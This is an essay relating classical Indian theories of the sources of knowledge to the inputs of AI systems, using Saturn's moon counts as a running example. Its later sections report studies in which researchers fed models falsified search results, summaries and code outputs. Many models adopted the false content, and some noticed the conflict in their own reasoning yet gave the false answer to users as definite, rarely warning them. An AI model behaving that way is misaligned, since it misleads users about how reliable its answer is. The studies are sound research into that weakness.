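# Sources of Warranted Belief for AI Systems in Non-Western Epistemologies

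## Indian sources of knowledge and the inputs of an AI

Classical Indian philosophers argued for close to two thousand years about where knowledge comes from. This field is called the theory of pramāṇa, Sanskrit for "source of knowledge", and the main candidates are perception, inference and testimony, meaning what people learn from words. People who build and use AI systems face a related problem. A chatbot can draw on its training, its own reasoning, search engines and other programs, and what its users tell it, and these sources often conflict.

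Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how many moons Saturn has. The model recalls 146. A search brings up NASA's *Saturn Moons*, which gives 274. The user insists on 285, having seen that number in EarthSky's *More moons for Jupiter and Saturn! New totals here* (2026). All three figures are out of date, since Saturn had 293 confirmed moons by June 2026. *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists 460 satellites, and subtracting those of the other planets and Pluto leaves 293.

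Checking how each number came about is more helpful here than a fixed ranking of the channels. A model that always puts search above the user ends up with 274, which is further off than the user's number. Another search might return an older copy of NASA's *Saturn Moons* that gives 146, and the model's recollection would then seem to have official backing. NASA's page records a batch of 128 moons confirmed in March 2025, which raised the count from 146 to 274. EarthSky reports that the Minor Planet Center, the clearing house for such discoveries, announced 11 more on 16 March 2026, bringing the total to 285. All three figures were correct at one time, and the user's is the newest.

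Indian epistemologists characteristically judge whether a belief is justified by asking which process produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, such theories about a belief's pedigree dominate the mainstream of the tradition. These philosophers start from ordinary talk, in which people defend a claim by saying "he's over there, I can see him" and attack one by pointing out that nobody could recognise a face at that distance.

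### Cognition, knowledge and source

A cognition (jñāna) is a single moment of awareness, such as seeing a pot, inferring that there is fire on a hill, or understanding what a friend has just said. It can be true or false, although most schools regard truth as normal and error as the deviation. A cognition is not quite a belief, because it is momentary. It leaves behind a lasting disposition (saṃskāra), and a stored belief is only as good as the cognition that formed it.

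Knowledge (pramā) is a true cognition that arose in the right way. A lucky guess is not knowledge, because nothing in how it arose ties it to the fact. Indian schools disagree about what counts as the right way. For the realist schools, including Nyāya, the school of logic, and Mīmāṃsā, the school of Vedic interpretation, the cognition must originate in the facts. For Yogācāra Buddhists, who are idealists, it must guide action that gets people what they want. Some authors also require novelty. The English commentary on the Jain manual *Parikshamukham* attributes to Sāṃkhya, a dualist school, and to one branch of Mīmāṃsā the view that knowledge ascertains something not ascertained before. Commentators then had to address whether a person who keeps looking at the same thing continues to have knowledge.

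A source of knowledge (pramāṇa) is a process that produces true cognition in the right way. A pseudo-source (ābhāsa, "semblance") looks the same to the person but produces error. In the stock example, a man mistakes a rope for a snake. The Indian authors hold that he had only a semblance of perception, whereas in English one would normally say that his perception misled him. Likewise, a fallacious reason is a semblance of a reason, and a false report is a semblance of testimony.

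By definition, a genuine source never yields a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states explicitly that reliability alone is not enough. A process that is right ninety-nine times in a hundred is not acting as a source the one time it is wrong. The Sanskrit words for perception and testimony work like the English verb "know" in that they apply only when the resulting belief is true. The schools supported this view in different ways. Yogācāra Buddhists identified the process with the knowledge it produces, so a source could not operate without producing knowledge. The Vedic schools distinguished the two but still held that only pseudo-sources produce error.

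Suppose that sources of knowledge, by definition, cannot err. Then someone who read NASA's page in February 2026 and came to believe that Saturn had 274 moons gained knowledge by testimony, while someone who read the same words with the same care in May gained only a semblance of it. Neither reader could have told the difference by examining the page more closely. This is the definition's main drawback, at least for anyone who wants to use it as a guide.

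### Which schools accept which sources

The schools agreed on these definitions far more than on the list of sources. Wisdom Library's *Prasthanatrayi Swaminarayan Bhashyam (Study)* arranges the schools in a series, each accepting one more source than the last. The history was messier, but the series is a good way to learn their positions.

| School | Outlook | Sources of knowledge it accepts |
|---|---|---|
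| Cārvāka | Materialist | Perception |
| Buddhist epistemologists | Dignāga, Dharmakīrti and their followers | Perception, inference |
| Vaiśeṣika | Realist, close to Nyāya | Perception, inference |
| Sāṃkhya | Dualist | Perception, inference, testimony |
| Nyāya | Logic and realism | Perception, inference, testimony, comparison |
| Mīmāṃsā, Prābhākara branch | Vedic interpretation | The four of Nyāya, and postulation |
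| Mīmāṃsā, Bhāṭṭa branch | Vedic interpretation | The same five, and non-perception (knowing an absence) |
| Advaita Vedānta | Non-dualist | The same six as the Bhāṭṭas |

A school can leave a source off its list for two different reasons, which the table does not distinguish. Cārvāka leaves out inference because it denies that inference gives knowledge. The Cārvākas argued that an inference needs a general rule, and nobody has observed every case that the rule covers. They also rejected testimony, because the hearer has to assume that the speaker tells the truth. Their target was the use of inference to prove that God exists or that people survive death. The standard reply was that nobody could act without relying on generalisations, and that the sceptic relies on them even when he speaks, because his words have to keep their meanings from one use to the next.

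The Buddhists and Vaiśeṣika, by contrast, accept learning from a trustworthy speaker but class it as inference. The hearer reasons that the speaker is trustworthy and has said something, so it is true. They may well believe the same people as Nyāya does, but they disagree with Nyāya about what the hearer is doing and what conditions must be met before the hearer is entitled to believe.

Some philosophers accepted a different number of sources than their school did. According to the notes to an edition of the *Tattva Kaumudi*, a Sāṃkhya commentary, a group of older Nyāya philosophers accepted only perception, inference and testimony. Within Vedānta, Śaṅkara accepted all six sources, while Rāmānuja accepted three. Other candidates included gesture and rumour. An early Nyāya commentator defined rumour as a chain of testimony whose first speaker nobody knows.

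The dates of these authors are approximate, especially the early ones. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *The Nyāya School of Indian Philosophy* dates Nyāya's founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra* of Gautama, to anywhere between the sixth century BC and the second century CE. It dates the oldest surviving commentary, by Vātsyāyana, to the second century, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates it to the fourth. Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist of the second century, attacked the whole project of listing sources of knowledge. Dignāga in the sixth century and Dharmakīrti in the early seventh then developed a systematic Buddhist logic. Uddyotakara, also in the sixth century, replied for Nyāya while borrowing heavily from Dignāga. Kumārila, from whom the Bhāṭṭa branch of Mīmāṃsā descends, taught Prabhākara, whose rival branch dates from the late seventh century. Śaṅkara, the leading philosopher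 of Advaita Vedānta, and Jayanta Bhaṭṭa of Nyāya both belong to the eighth century. Udayana wrote in the eleventh century. Gaṅgeśa later reorganised the whole Nyāya theory, and Annambhaṭṭa wrote about it in the seventeenth century.

### Comparison and postulation

The two less familiar entries in the table each have a stock example. The example for comparison (upamāna) concerns the gavaya, a kind of wild buffalo. A man has heard the word but does not know what it means. He asks a forester, who tells him that a gavaya is like a cow and mentions a few differences. Later the man sees a strange animal, notices that it resembles a cow, remembers what the forester said, and realises that this is the animal called a gavaya.

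According to Nyāya, he has learned what a word refers to. He could not have learned this from the forester's description alone, or from seeing the animal without having been told its name, so Nyāya counts comparison as a separate source of knowledge.

Mīmāṃsā and Vedānta draw a different conclusion from the story. *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* explains that, for them, comparison yields knowledge of likeness. The man in the forest looks at the gavaya and realises that the cow at home is like the gavaya. He cannot be perceiving this, because the cow is somewhere else. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, a translation of a Buddhist survey of rival doctrines and its commentary, Kamlashila and Jha record why the Mīmāṃsā account changed. Śabara, an early authority of that school, held that the forester's statement was only verbal testimony, so comparison needed a different description. Mīmāṃsā interpreters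 also relied on likeness when a ritual called for a grain or an animal that was unavailable, because they had to name a similar one as a substitute.

Nyāya objects that the man in the forest is only remembering his cow. *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* rightly gives this objection little weight, since a man who has never compared the two animals has no likeness to remember. Nyāya's own version faces a different objection, that it is only inference. Vaiśeṣika treats testimony and the rest as inference, as *Parikshamukham* reports, and the forest example fits easily enough: the animal that resembles a cow in these respects is a gavaya, this animal does, so it is one. *Analogical reasoning and postulation*, a post on the Indian Philosophy Blog, discusses a further debate about whether postulation already covers the case. Nyāya probably has the weaker case on whether comparison counts as a separate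 source of knowledge. Its example still isolates a common situation, in which a description comes from one place and the thing itself is found in another.

Postulation (arthāpatti) is reasoning to what must be true for two known facts to both be true. For example, if Devadatta is fat but never eats during the day, he must eat at night, even though nobody has seen him do it.

Mīmāṃsā holds that this cannot be inference, because inference requires pervasion, the invariable link between a sign and what it proves, as between smoke and fire. People have seen smoke and fire together in kitchens, but they have not observed cases in which fat men who fast by day turn out to eat at night. Nyāya answers that the link exists and that people know it through its contrapositive, that anyone who does not eat at night is not a fat man who fasts by day. Maitra, for instance, eats by day and not at night.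 It follows from this rule that Devadatta, who is fat and fasts by day, eats at night. Nyāya calls this a "negative-only" inference, since both the sign and what it proves are absent in every known case apart from Devadatta.

They disagree about whether a thinker needs a general rule before he can draw a conclusion, or whether a conflict between two facts is enough to justify a third. Critics of postulation showed the weakness of the second view with the example of a man travelling down a river by boat. The hour at which he should have arrived has passed, so presumably he has arrived, but the boat may have been late. Two facts establish a third only when nothing else could reconcile them. The same condition applies to the counts of Saturn's moons. If 146 and 274 were both sound official counts, astronomers must have confirmed more moons between the two counts, but one of the numbers might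 have been a mistake. Without the 128 moons on NASA's page, which rule out a mistake, the conclusion would be only a decent guess.

### What an AI system has to go on

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. Training sets the program's internal numbers, called weights, mostly by running it over enormous quantities of text and correcting its predictions. The context is all the input available to the model while it produces an answer. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it finishes a task.

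Philosophers have so far concentrated on the people who rely on AI outputs. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether humans have good grounds for beliefs based on those outputs, and treats AI as an extension of human knowers that may or may not become a knower itself. The Indian question applies earlier, to the system's inputs. Applying it does not require deciding whether models really have beliefs, as long as "belief" covers whatever a model asserts and acts on.

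A current system may have six kinds of input:

- its trained weights, which hold whatever it can state with no document in view;
- the text that a user types;
- documents that a search or a file lookup places in the context;
- the returns of other tools, such as a calculator, a database or a second model;
- sensor data, for instance images, sound or temperature readings;
- its own reasoning, the intermediate steps that it writes out and then reads back.

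This list sorts material by the channel through which it arrives, whereas the Indian lists sort it by the process that is supposed to make it true. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its Claude models should think and behave, groups tool results, documents and search results together as "conversational inputs". This class is useful for settling whose instructions count. If a user shares an email containing an order, the order is information for Claude, which need not obey it. The class is too broad for deciding what to believe, and Anthropic distinguishes between sources within it. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

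A search result is testimony, even though it arrives through a tool. In the Saturn case, the search engine found a page on which NASA reported what astronomers had confirmed, so the claim came through a chain of testimony with at least two links. The useful questions are whether NASA knows, whether it is honest, and when it made the claim, as they would be for any speaker. Whether the search engine works properly is a separate question, and in this case it worked perfectly. A calculator's output has no such speaker behind it and is closer to inference. A thermometer reading is closer to perception, though how close is disputed.

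The weights fit the Indian list even less well. The figure 146 comes out of them rather like a memory, but the model never counted any moons. Somebody wrote the number down and the training text included it, so the model is passing on testimony from a speaker who can no longer be identified. The same weights also carry the model's grasp of English and arithmetic, so they contribute to every inference it draws and every sentence it understands.

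User text is just as mixed. A user who writes "It's 285" is giving plain testimony. If the user pastes in the EarthSky article, the testimony is EarthSky's, and the user only relays it. If the user writes out 274 plus 11, the model can check the sum, but the 11 still comes from somebody else.

A single Indian source of knowledge can also be spread over several inputs. Suppose a user tells an agent that the accounts are in an odd format, like a spreadsheet with the rows and columns swapped. Later, the agent opens a file that looks like that and identifies it as the accounts. This has the same structure as the example of the forester and the gavaya. The user's message corresponds to the forester's description, and the file returned by the tool corresponds to the animal.

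An agent can also pass a question to a second copy of the same model. Anthropic's scheme treats the reply as a conversational input, like the calculator's output. In Indian terms, the reply is testimony. But both copies learned from the same texts, so if both answer 146, the second answer adds no support for the number.

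## Perception and what an AI can observe through tools

Vātsyāyana, the early Nyāya commentator, gives the example of a man who hears that there is a fire. As he gets closer he sees smoke and infers the fire, and when he arrives he sees the fire itself. In Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya's translation (*Nyaya philosophy*, 1967), Vātsyāyana concludes that someone who knows a thing from testimony still wants to infer it, someone who has inferred it still wants to see it, and someone who has seen it stops enquiring. Nyāya ranks perception above the other sources partly for this reason and partly because the others depend on it.

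An AI agent gets much of its information from tools. If it treats a tool's output as a perception, it will stop enquiring when the output arrives. But if the output is really somebody's report, the agent has stopped at the stage where the man had only heard about the fire.

### The Nyāya definition

Gautama's *Nyāya-sūtra* (1.1.4) defines perception as knowledge that results from contact between a sense and its object, is not due to words, does not err, and is definite. According to Uddyotakara, "knowledge" excludes pleasure, "contact" excludes inference, "not due to words" excludes testimony, "does not err" excludes illusion, and "definite" excludes doubt.

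In Nyāya, seeing a pot requires more than contact between the eye and the pot. The self must also connect with the mind, and the mind with the eye. Vātsyāyana explains that the definition of perception mentions only contact between sense and object because that is the cause peculiar to perception. The Sanskrit word for contact literally means "drawing near", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Concepts in Classical Indian Philosophy* points out, so it can cover sight and hearing as well as touch. Some kinds of contact do not produce perception. In an example Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya include, a man looking at a wall does not see a cloth hanging on its far side, even though his eye is in contact with the wall and the wall is in contact with the cloth.

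*The Term “avyapadeśyam” in Gautama’s Definition of Perception* (Bhattacharya, 2021) traces almost a thousand years of debate among Nyāya philosophers about the phrase "not due to words." Vātsyāyana considers an opponent who says that all perception is verbal, because people always know a thing along with its name. He replies that someone who has never learned the name sees the same thing as someone who has, and that words become involved when people report what they see. Later authors discussed a harder case, in which a person who does not know the word "cow" is looking at a cow when somebody tells him, "This is a cow." Śrīdhara and Udayana held that the knowledge he gains is verbal, even though he also sees the cow, because the words contribute the most to it.

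Vācaspati Miśra, who wrote in the ninth or tenth century, disagreed. He took "not due to words" as a label for perception without concepts and "definite" as a label for perception with them. Most Nyāya authors, however, treated both phrases as conditions that every perception must meet. On their interpretation, "not due to words" means that words must not cause the cognition, though people can put it into words afterwards. This interpretation is more useful for machines, whose readings usually arrive as text or numbers.

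### Perception without concepts

Dignāga, the Buddhist logician, defined perception as cognition free of conceptual construction. Visual awareness grasps blue, but not the judgment "it is blue". Someone who has never come across garlic can smell it, but cannot smell it *as garlic*. The mind adds the label, and people mistake it for part of what they sense.

The Buddhists had two main arguments for this. First, hearing the words "garlic is pungent" is nothing like smelling garlic, so words and senses must have different objects. Second, these Buddhists held that only things that have effects are real, and only a particular clove, not garlic in general, can flavour a dish or ruin it.

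Nyāya philosophers replied that sandalwood really is brown and fragrant, so a person who perceives it that way perceives it correctly. They held that the concepts are features of things, which people learn from encountering those features before. Dignāga's school objected that applying a concept takes memory, and an eye cannot remember anything. Kumārila answered with the example of a man who walks from bright sunshine into a dim room. At first he can make nothing out, but a moment later he sees what is there. Kumārila argued that this later awareness is still perception, because the man's eyes have been in contact with the same objects throughout.

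If Dignāga is right, a camera's raw pixel values might be a perception, but the label "pedestrian" is a construction. This distinction helps locate errors, since the pixels may be accurate when the label is wrong. But an agent that has to decide whether to brake needs the label, so Nyāya's wider definition, which can count the label as perception, is more practical as long as the agent's designers remember that part of the label's content comes from training.

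### Illusion

The two main realist explanations of illusion disagree about whether a cognition can be false. Nyāya holds that it can. When a man sees a rope as a snake, his memory of snakes supplies a feature the rope lacks, and he attributes it to the thing in front of him. He is right that something is there but wrong about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "misplacement" theory. It implies that illusion depends on earlier true perception.

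The Prābhākara branch of Mīmāṃsā holds that no cognition is false. Its example is a person who picks up a piece of mother-of-pearl and exclaims, "Silver!" He perceives the shell and remembers silver, and neither cognition is false. His mistake is failing to notice the difference between them.

Yogācāra Buddhists took illusion as evidence that the object of a perception need not lie outside the mind. Illusion also caused a problem for Dignāga's definition of perception. A man with jaundice still sees things as yellow, and a person with an eye defect still sees two moons, even after others have convinced them that they are mistaken, so the error seems to lie in the senses themselves. Wisdom Library's *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* reports that Śāntarakṣita, a later Buddhist, concluded that such illusions would count as perception unless the definition had an extra clause to exclude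 them.

All of these errors have counterparts in machines. An image classifier that labels a rope "snake" wrongly attributes to it a feature learned from other pictures. A badly adjusted thermometer is more like the double moon, because its reading stays wrong even when the agent knows about the fault, and the agent can only correct for it. Mistaking a shell for silver is like the error of an agent that opens NASA's page on Saturn, recalls the old count of 146 moons from training, and writes that the page gives 146 when it gives 274. The agent has lost track of which figure came from the page and which came from training.

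### Which tool returns are observations

The table applies the Nyāya definition to four kinds of tool return.

| Return | Contact with the thing itself | Independent of anyone's statement | How it could err | How it could be indefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or sensor reading | Yes, if live and aimed at the thing | Yes | Faulty instrument, wrong label | Blurred image |
| Result of a calculation | No, the program works from its inputs | Only if the inputs are | Bug, wrong input | Too little precision |
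| Search result | No, only with a page about it | No | False or outdated page | Pages that disagree |
| Sub-agent's summary | No, only with another model's text | No | Misreading, invention | Vague wording |

A sensor reading has the best claim to be an observation. An agent receives "21.4 °C" as text, like nearly everything else, but on the majority Nyāya interpretation it can be said to perceive more than text, because the temperature of the air produced those digits and nobody had to state it. If a technician typed "21.4 °C" into a log, the agent would receive the same characters as testimony. This argument works only if the thermometer counts as one of the agent's senses. Nyāya philosophers were thinking of eyes and ears, and their definition does not settle whether a thermometer counts.

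Mīmāṃsā adds two useful conditions for perception. Its founding text says that perception is of what is present, which rules out treating yesterday's camera frame as a view of the room now. An early commentator rearranged the wording so that the object that appears in the cognition must be the one in contact with the senses. Even a sharp picture from a camera labelled "front door" fails this condition if the camera points at the back yard.

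Program outputs can come from observation or inference. A command that lists the files in a folder reads the disk and is close to a sensor. A program that multiplies two numbers carries out an inference, and if the agent wrote the program, the inference is largely the agent's own.

Search results and summaries are testimony, and the agent has direct contact only with their text. It can observe that a page gives Saturn 274 moons, but it has no more contact with the moons than a person has with the cloth behind the wall. Gaṅgeśa later objected that "contact" was both too wide and too narrow, and defined perception as awareness that does not have another awareness as its chief instrument. What an agent learns about Saturn from a search depends on what astronomers observed, so it is not perception under his definition either.

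A picture with a caption is like the case of the man and the cow. If an agent identifies the animal in a photograph only because the caption names it, it has learned the name from testimony, even though the image was in view.

### When a search finds nothing

People also learn that things are absent. Vātsyāyana compares a source of knowledge to a lamp, which shows what is in a room and thereby what is not. Phanibhusana, the modern commentator whose explanations Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya translate, adds that after a burglary even a boy with a lamp can find out what is missing. This reasoning depends on a condition Vātsyāyana states, that the observer would have seen the thing if it were there.

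The schools disagreed about which source gives us knowledge of an absence. Dharmakīrti said it was inference. If an elephant were in the room, I would perceive it, and I don't, so there is no elephant. The Nyāya philosopher Uddyotakara held that people sometimes see an absence directly, as when somebody looks for his glasses on the table and sees that they are not there. The Bhāṭṭas argued that perception reveals only what is present, and they made non-perception a separate source. Nyāya had trouble answering them because the idea of the missing glasses comes entirely from memory, and if memory can contribute that much to a perception, it is hard to say where perception ends.

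The condition has to hold whichever school is right. Glasses may be hidden on a cluttered table, and an unlit lamp shows nothing either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dharmakīrti allowed such reasoning to establish that a particular object is absent from a particular situation, but not that a whole class of things does not exist.

Suppose an agent is asked whether astronomers have confirmed more moons of Saturn since March 2025. It searches NASA's page, finds no batch later than the 128 moons of that month, and answers that there are none. The answer misses the 11 moons announced in March 2026. The agent established only the absence of a later batch on the page, which would not have shown the new moons until somebody updated it.

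A search through a program's source code can give better evidence that something is absent. Before deleting a function, an agent might search every file for the function's name. An empty result shows that nothing in those files uses the function, provided that the search didn't skip a folder and the code always spells the name out in full rather than assembling it from pieces while the program runs. If the list is empty because the search tool crashed, it is no more evidence of absence than failing to see something in a room where the lamp is unlit.

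How strongly an empty search result suggests that a thing is absent depends on d, the probability that the search would find the thing if it were there. If p is the probability before the search that the thing is there, the probability after an empty result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). With p at 50%, an empty result lowers the probability to about 5% if d is 95%, but only to about 41% if d is 30%. The Indian authors in effect required d to be 1. Few web searches come near that, since a search tool may return only a handful of pages from an incomplete index.

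### What models do with false returns

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how 14 models respond when a tool returns something false. They gave the models three tools and altered the part of each result that mattered for the answer.

The researchers used 418 factual questions for web search. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, for example naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current one. The second tool was a sub-agent that summarised papers and novels in five sentences, one of them false. One summary replaced "attention" with "convolution" as the basis of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers changed the size of every number it printed by 1% to 100% and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

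They measured adoption, which is how often the false content ended up in a model's final answer. They also measured the override rate, which is adoption on only those items that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate shows how often a false tool result displaced a correct answer.

| Average over 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
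| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption of the false content | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Lowest and highest adoption by any model | 41.1%, 83.4% | 22.5%, 61.4% | 4.9%, 60.4% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Models adopted absurd answers less often, but they still adopted some. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, models adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and wildly implausible dates or numbers 36.9% of the time. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of the false numbers that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed.

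Yang and colleagues also tested four frontier models with the plausible false search results, using 90 of the questions. Adoption rates were 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. Override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%. These rates are based on a single attempt without the tool and on few questions, so the differences between the four models mean little.

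Some of this deference is reasonable. A model that gets 93% of sums right by itself should normally prefer the output of a working program, and a model trained last year should often prefer a recent page on who holds an office. Deference is harder to excuse on facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after seeing the altered search results. Across all questions with permanent answers, the override rate was still 53.9%.

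More troublingly, two Qwen models that write out their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of the code-task runs in which they went on to adopt the false number. Their reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of those runs. Yet across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content warned the user, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave warnings unusually often. By the Nyāya definition, a cognition still in doubt is not a perception, but these models presented a doubtful number to the user as definite.

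Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of three models could tell false code returns from correct ones almost perfectly. The models therefore contained the information needed to distinguish the two, but often did not use it in their answers. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake, by contrast, cannot tell from the experience alone that anything is wrong.

### The same content from a tool, a user or a document

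The researchers then gave six of the models the same kinds of false content in three ways: as a tool return, as something the user had found or heard, and as background text under a "Context" heading.

| Average adoption, six models | Tool return | User text | Retrieved context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

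Search results and summaries are reports whatever form they arrive in, and the models treated them much the same in all three. For code output, the form mattered. The models treated a program's number as a result, but treated a number stated by a user as a claim to check. On sums they could do unaided, they adopted a false number 39.4% of the time when it came from a program and 0.2% of the time when a user simply stated it.

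Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is weakened because the three conditions also differed in which tools the model had and how the exchange ran. In the code task, the tool version told the model to use the program, while the user version gave it a bare number and an expression it could work out itself. The gap may therefore partly reflect the model following the instruction. The comparison still shows that how cautiously a model treats a number in a message does not predict how cautiously it treats the same number from a tool.

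The problem persisted in longer tasks. In one task, a sub-agent read a long document and wrote a report of eight to ten sentences, and the researchers altered the one sentence that determined the answer to a multiple-choice question. Seven models chose the wrong option 94.7% of the time. In another task, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their average accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results, and between 19.8% and 26.2% when both tool results were false.

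None of the remedies worked well. Telling models to verify conflicting returns with further tool calls cut adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the returns were correct. Telling them to compare returns with prior knowledge cut search adoption more, to 67.6%, but made them less accurate when search results were correct. Labelling search results as low-reliability cut adoption to 70.3%. Further training gave small or inconsistent gains. Adjusting the models' internal activity reduced adoption in the code task, but strong adjustments also made the models less accurate when returns were correct.

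### Deference to a learned graph tool

A tool can also be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to assign research papers to one of 40 subject classes. The agents could call a graph neural network, a program trained to classify each paper partly from papers linked to it by citation. The network's output is another system's inference rather than an observation of the paper, so it is not reliably true.

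The agents ran on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smallest could hardly use the tool. Among the others, agreement with the tool's label rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The tool could also supply an anomaly score, a warning that its label might be wrong. In 83% of cases, the largest model called the tool exactly once and accepted its label without checking the score.

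Wang and Vemuri calculated how much accuracy this lost by comparing the agent with the graph tool to a hypothetical perfect selector, which picks the best answer for each paper from agents with the graph tool, a simpler tool, or no tool. For papers whose neighbours mostly belong to the same class, the selector's advantage grew from 12 percentage points at 3 billion weights to 22 at 7 billion. At the larger size, an agent that could look up the neighbours' labels was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with the graph tool.

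The second agent did not have the lookup tool, so it could not have chosen the better method. Its alternative was to classify the paper from the text alone, and the same model scored only 42% that way. Following the tool it had was a good policy on average, but the agent erred by ignoring the warning score and barely distinguishing between cases.

The finding that larger models defer more also has limits. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and agreement had almost levelled off by 3 billion weights. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted false tool outputs less often, though not with every tool. Their study measured something different from the first, which tracked agreement with a genuine tool, where agreeing is often correct.

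Mistral and OLMo, two models of similar size from other families, agreed with the graph tool less often than Qwen did, only 53% and 60% of the time. They were right in 32% and 36% of cases, while the tool alone was right in 49%, because they rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones.

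## Memory and inference

An agent that rejects a tool's answer has to rely on either what it retained from training or what it can work out for itself. The nearest Indian counterparts are memory and inference. Apart from the Cārvākas, the main schools accept inference as a source of knowledge, but most of them do not accept memory as one.

### Why Nyāya excludes memory

Cognitions leave lasting traces (saṃskāra) that people are not aware of and that stay inactive until something arouses them. These traces contribute to perception as well as recollection. Someone who sees a tree *as a tree* draws on traces of earlier trees, and someone looking at a distant piece of sandalwood may seem to smell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nyāya counts such cases as true perception with some memory mixed in.

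Recollection (smṛti) is narrower. Annambhaṭṭa defines it as cognition caused only by a trace, and calls every other cognition an experience (anubhava). According to *On the presentational unity of knowing in Nyāya* (Sylvan, 2025), Nyāya authors from about the tenth century onwards defined knowledge as experience that is true to its object. That definition excludes recollection, but they still needed a reason to adopt it.

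Mīmāṃsā philosophers denied that memory is a source of knowledge because recollection gives us nothing new. Jayanta and Udayana rejected this reason because it implies that someone who keeps looking at a pot has knowledge only at the first moment.

Jayanta's own reason was that the remembered object does not produce the recollection. A man can remember something in a distant country whether or not it still exists. Jayanta then had to explain why inference is any better, since people who see a swollen river infer rain that has already stopped. He answered that the inference is about the river, which is still there. Likewise, someone who infers that his brother will arrive tomorrow is thinking about a brother who exists today. This answer is rather strained, because the person learns from the river that it rained, and the rain is gone.

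Udayana had a better argument, which Matilal translates in *Memory*. A man mistakes a rope for a snake and runs away, and later he remembers a snake. His memory may be perfect, but it is false because the cognition that formed it was false. Udayana concluded that any truth a recollection has comes from that earlier cognition.

Matilal explains the point with a painting. Several people have copied it, some well and some badly, and then someone begins to doubt that the original is by a master. Settling the matter requires examining the original, not checking how exact the copies are. Accuracy of recall and truth also have different causes, since how well a person remembers depends on things like the intensity of the first experience, which has no bearing on whether the person was right.

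Udayana went further and argued that a recollection is never strictly true. A clay pot is dark before firing and red afterwards. If a man who saw the dark pot reproduces his cognition exactly after the firing, its content is "the pot is dark", which is now false. He can say "it was dark", but he did not see the darkness as past, so Udayana treats this as a new cognition formed with the help of memory. Unlike the point about borrowed truth, this argument depends on a very strict sense of "remember", and Matilal concedes that the ordinary word covers both cases.

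### The Jain reply

Jain philosophers count memory as a source of knowledge. *Contribution of the Jaina Logicians to Indian Epistemology* (1998) describes them as the only ones who do, but *Remembering Matilal on Remembering* finds the same view in Dvaita Vedānta, the dualist branch of Vedānta. The Jain logician Akalaṅka listed memory among the indirect sources, along with inference and recognition. He argued that memory must be a source because recognition results from it. For example, a person who recognizes Devadatta as the man he saw yesterday must remember seeing him.

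Hemacandra, a later Jain, attacked the claim that memory is not a source of warranted belief because it depends on an earlier cognition. *Sramana 2012 04* (2012) reports the Jain argument that this objection would also disqualify inference, which depends on earlier cognitions too. Someone who infers fire from smoke must already have perceived the smoke and learned that smoke goes with fire.

Nyāya philosophers could not easily reply that people learn something new from inference, because Jayanta and Udayana had given up novelty as a requirement. They could reply that a conclusion does not simply take its truth value from its basis, as an exact recollection does from the cognition it repeats. Das (2021), in *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck*, describes someone who mistakes a wisp of mist on a hill for smoke. If he infers that there is a fire, and the hill happens to be burning, his conclusion is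 true even though its basis is false, whether or not he has knowledge.

Sukhlalji Sanghavi, a modern scholar of Jainism, thought the quarrel was mostly about a word, since all sides agree that a faithful memory of a true cognition is true. He suggested that Hindu authors were reluctant to accept memory because *smṛti* was also their name for the law books, whose authority depends on the Vedas. Matilal found this ingenious but incomplete, for the reason the painting illustrates. Both sides would still advise someone who doubts a memory to go back to the cognition that formed it.

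### What a model retains from training

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. Weights resemble memory traces in that past input shaped them, they mostly cannot be read as sentences, and they have an effect only when something in the context activates them. For example, a model may answer "146" when asked how many moons Saturn has.

The comparison needs adjusting, though, because nobody has another person's memories. Nyāya uses this in one argument for an enduring self, since only the person who saw Devadatta yesterday can recognise him today. A model never observed Saturn's moons, so at most it remembers reading about them. On this account the figure 146 is a recollection of testimony, and it is good only if the astronomers counted correctly, the writer reported the count correctly, and training preserved it. An error at any of these points produces a wrong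 number, and the error can't be detected from the number alone.

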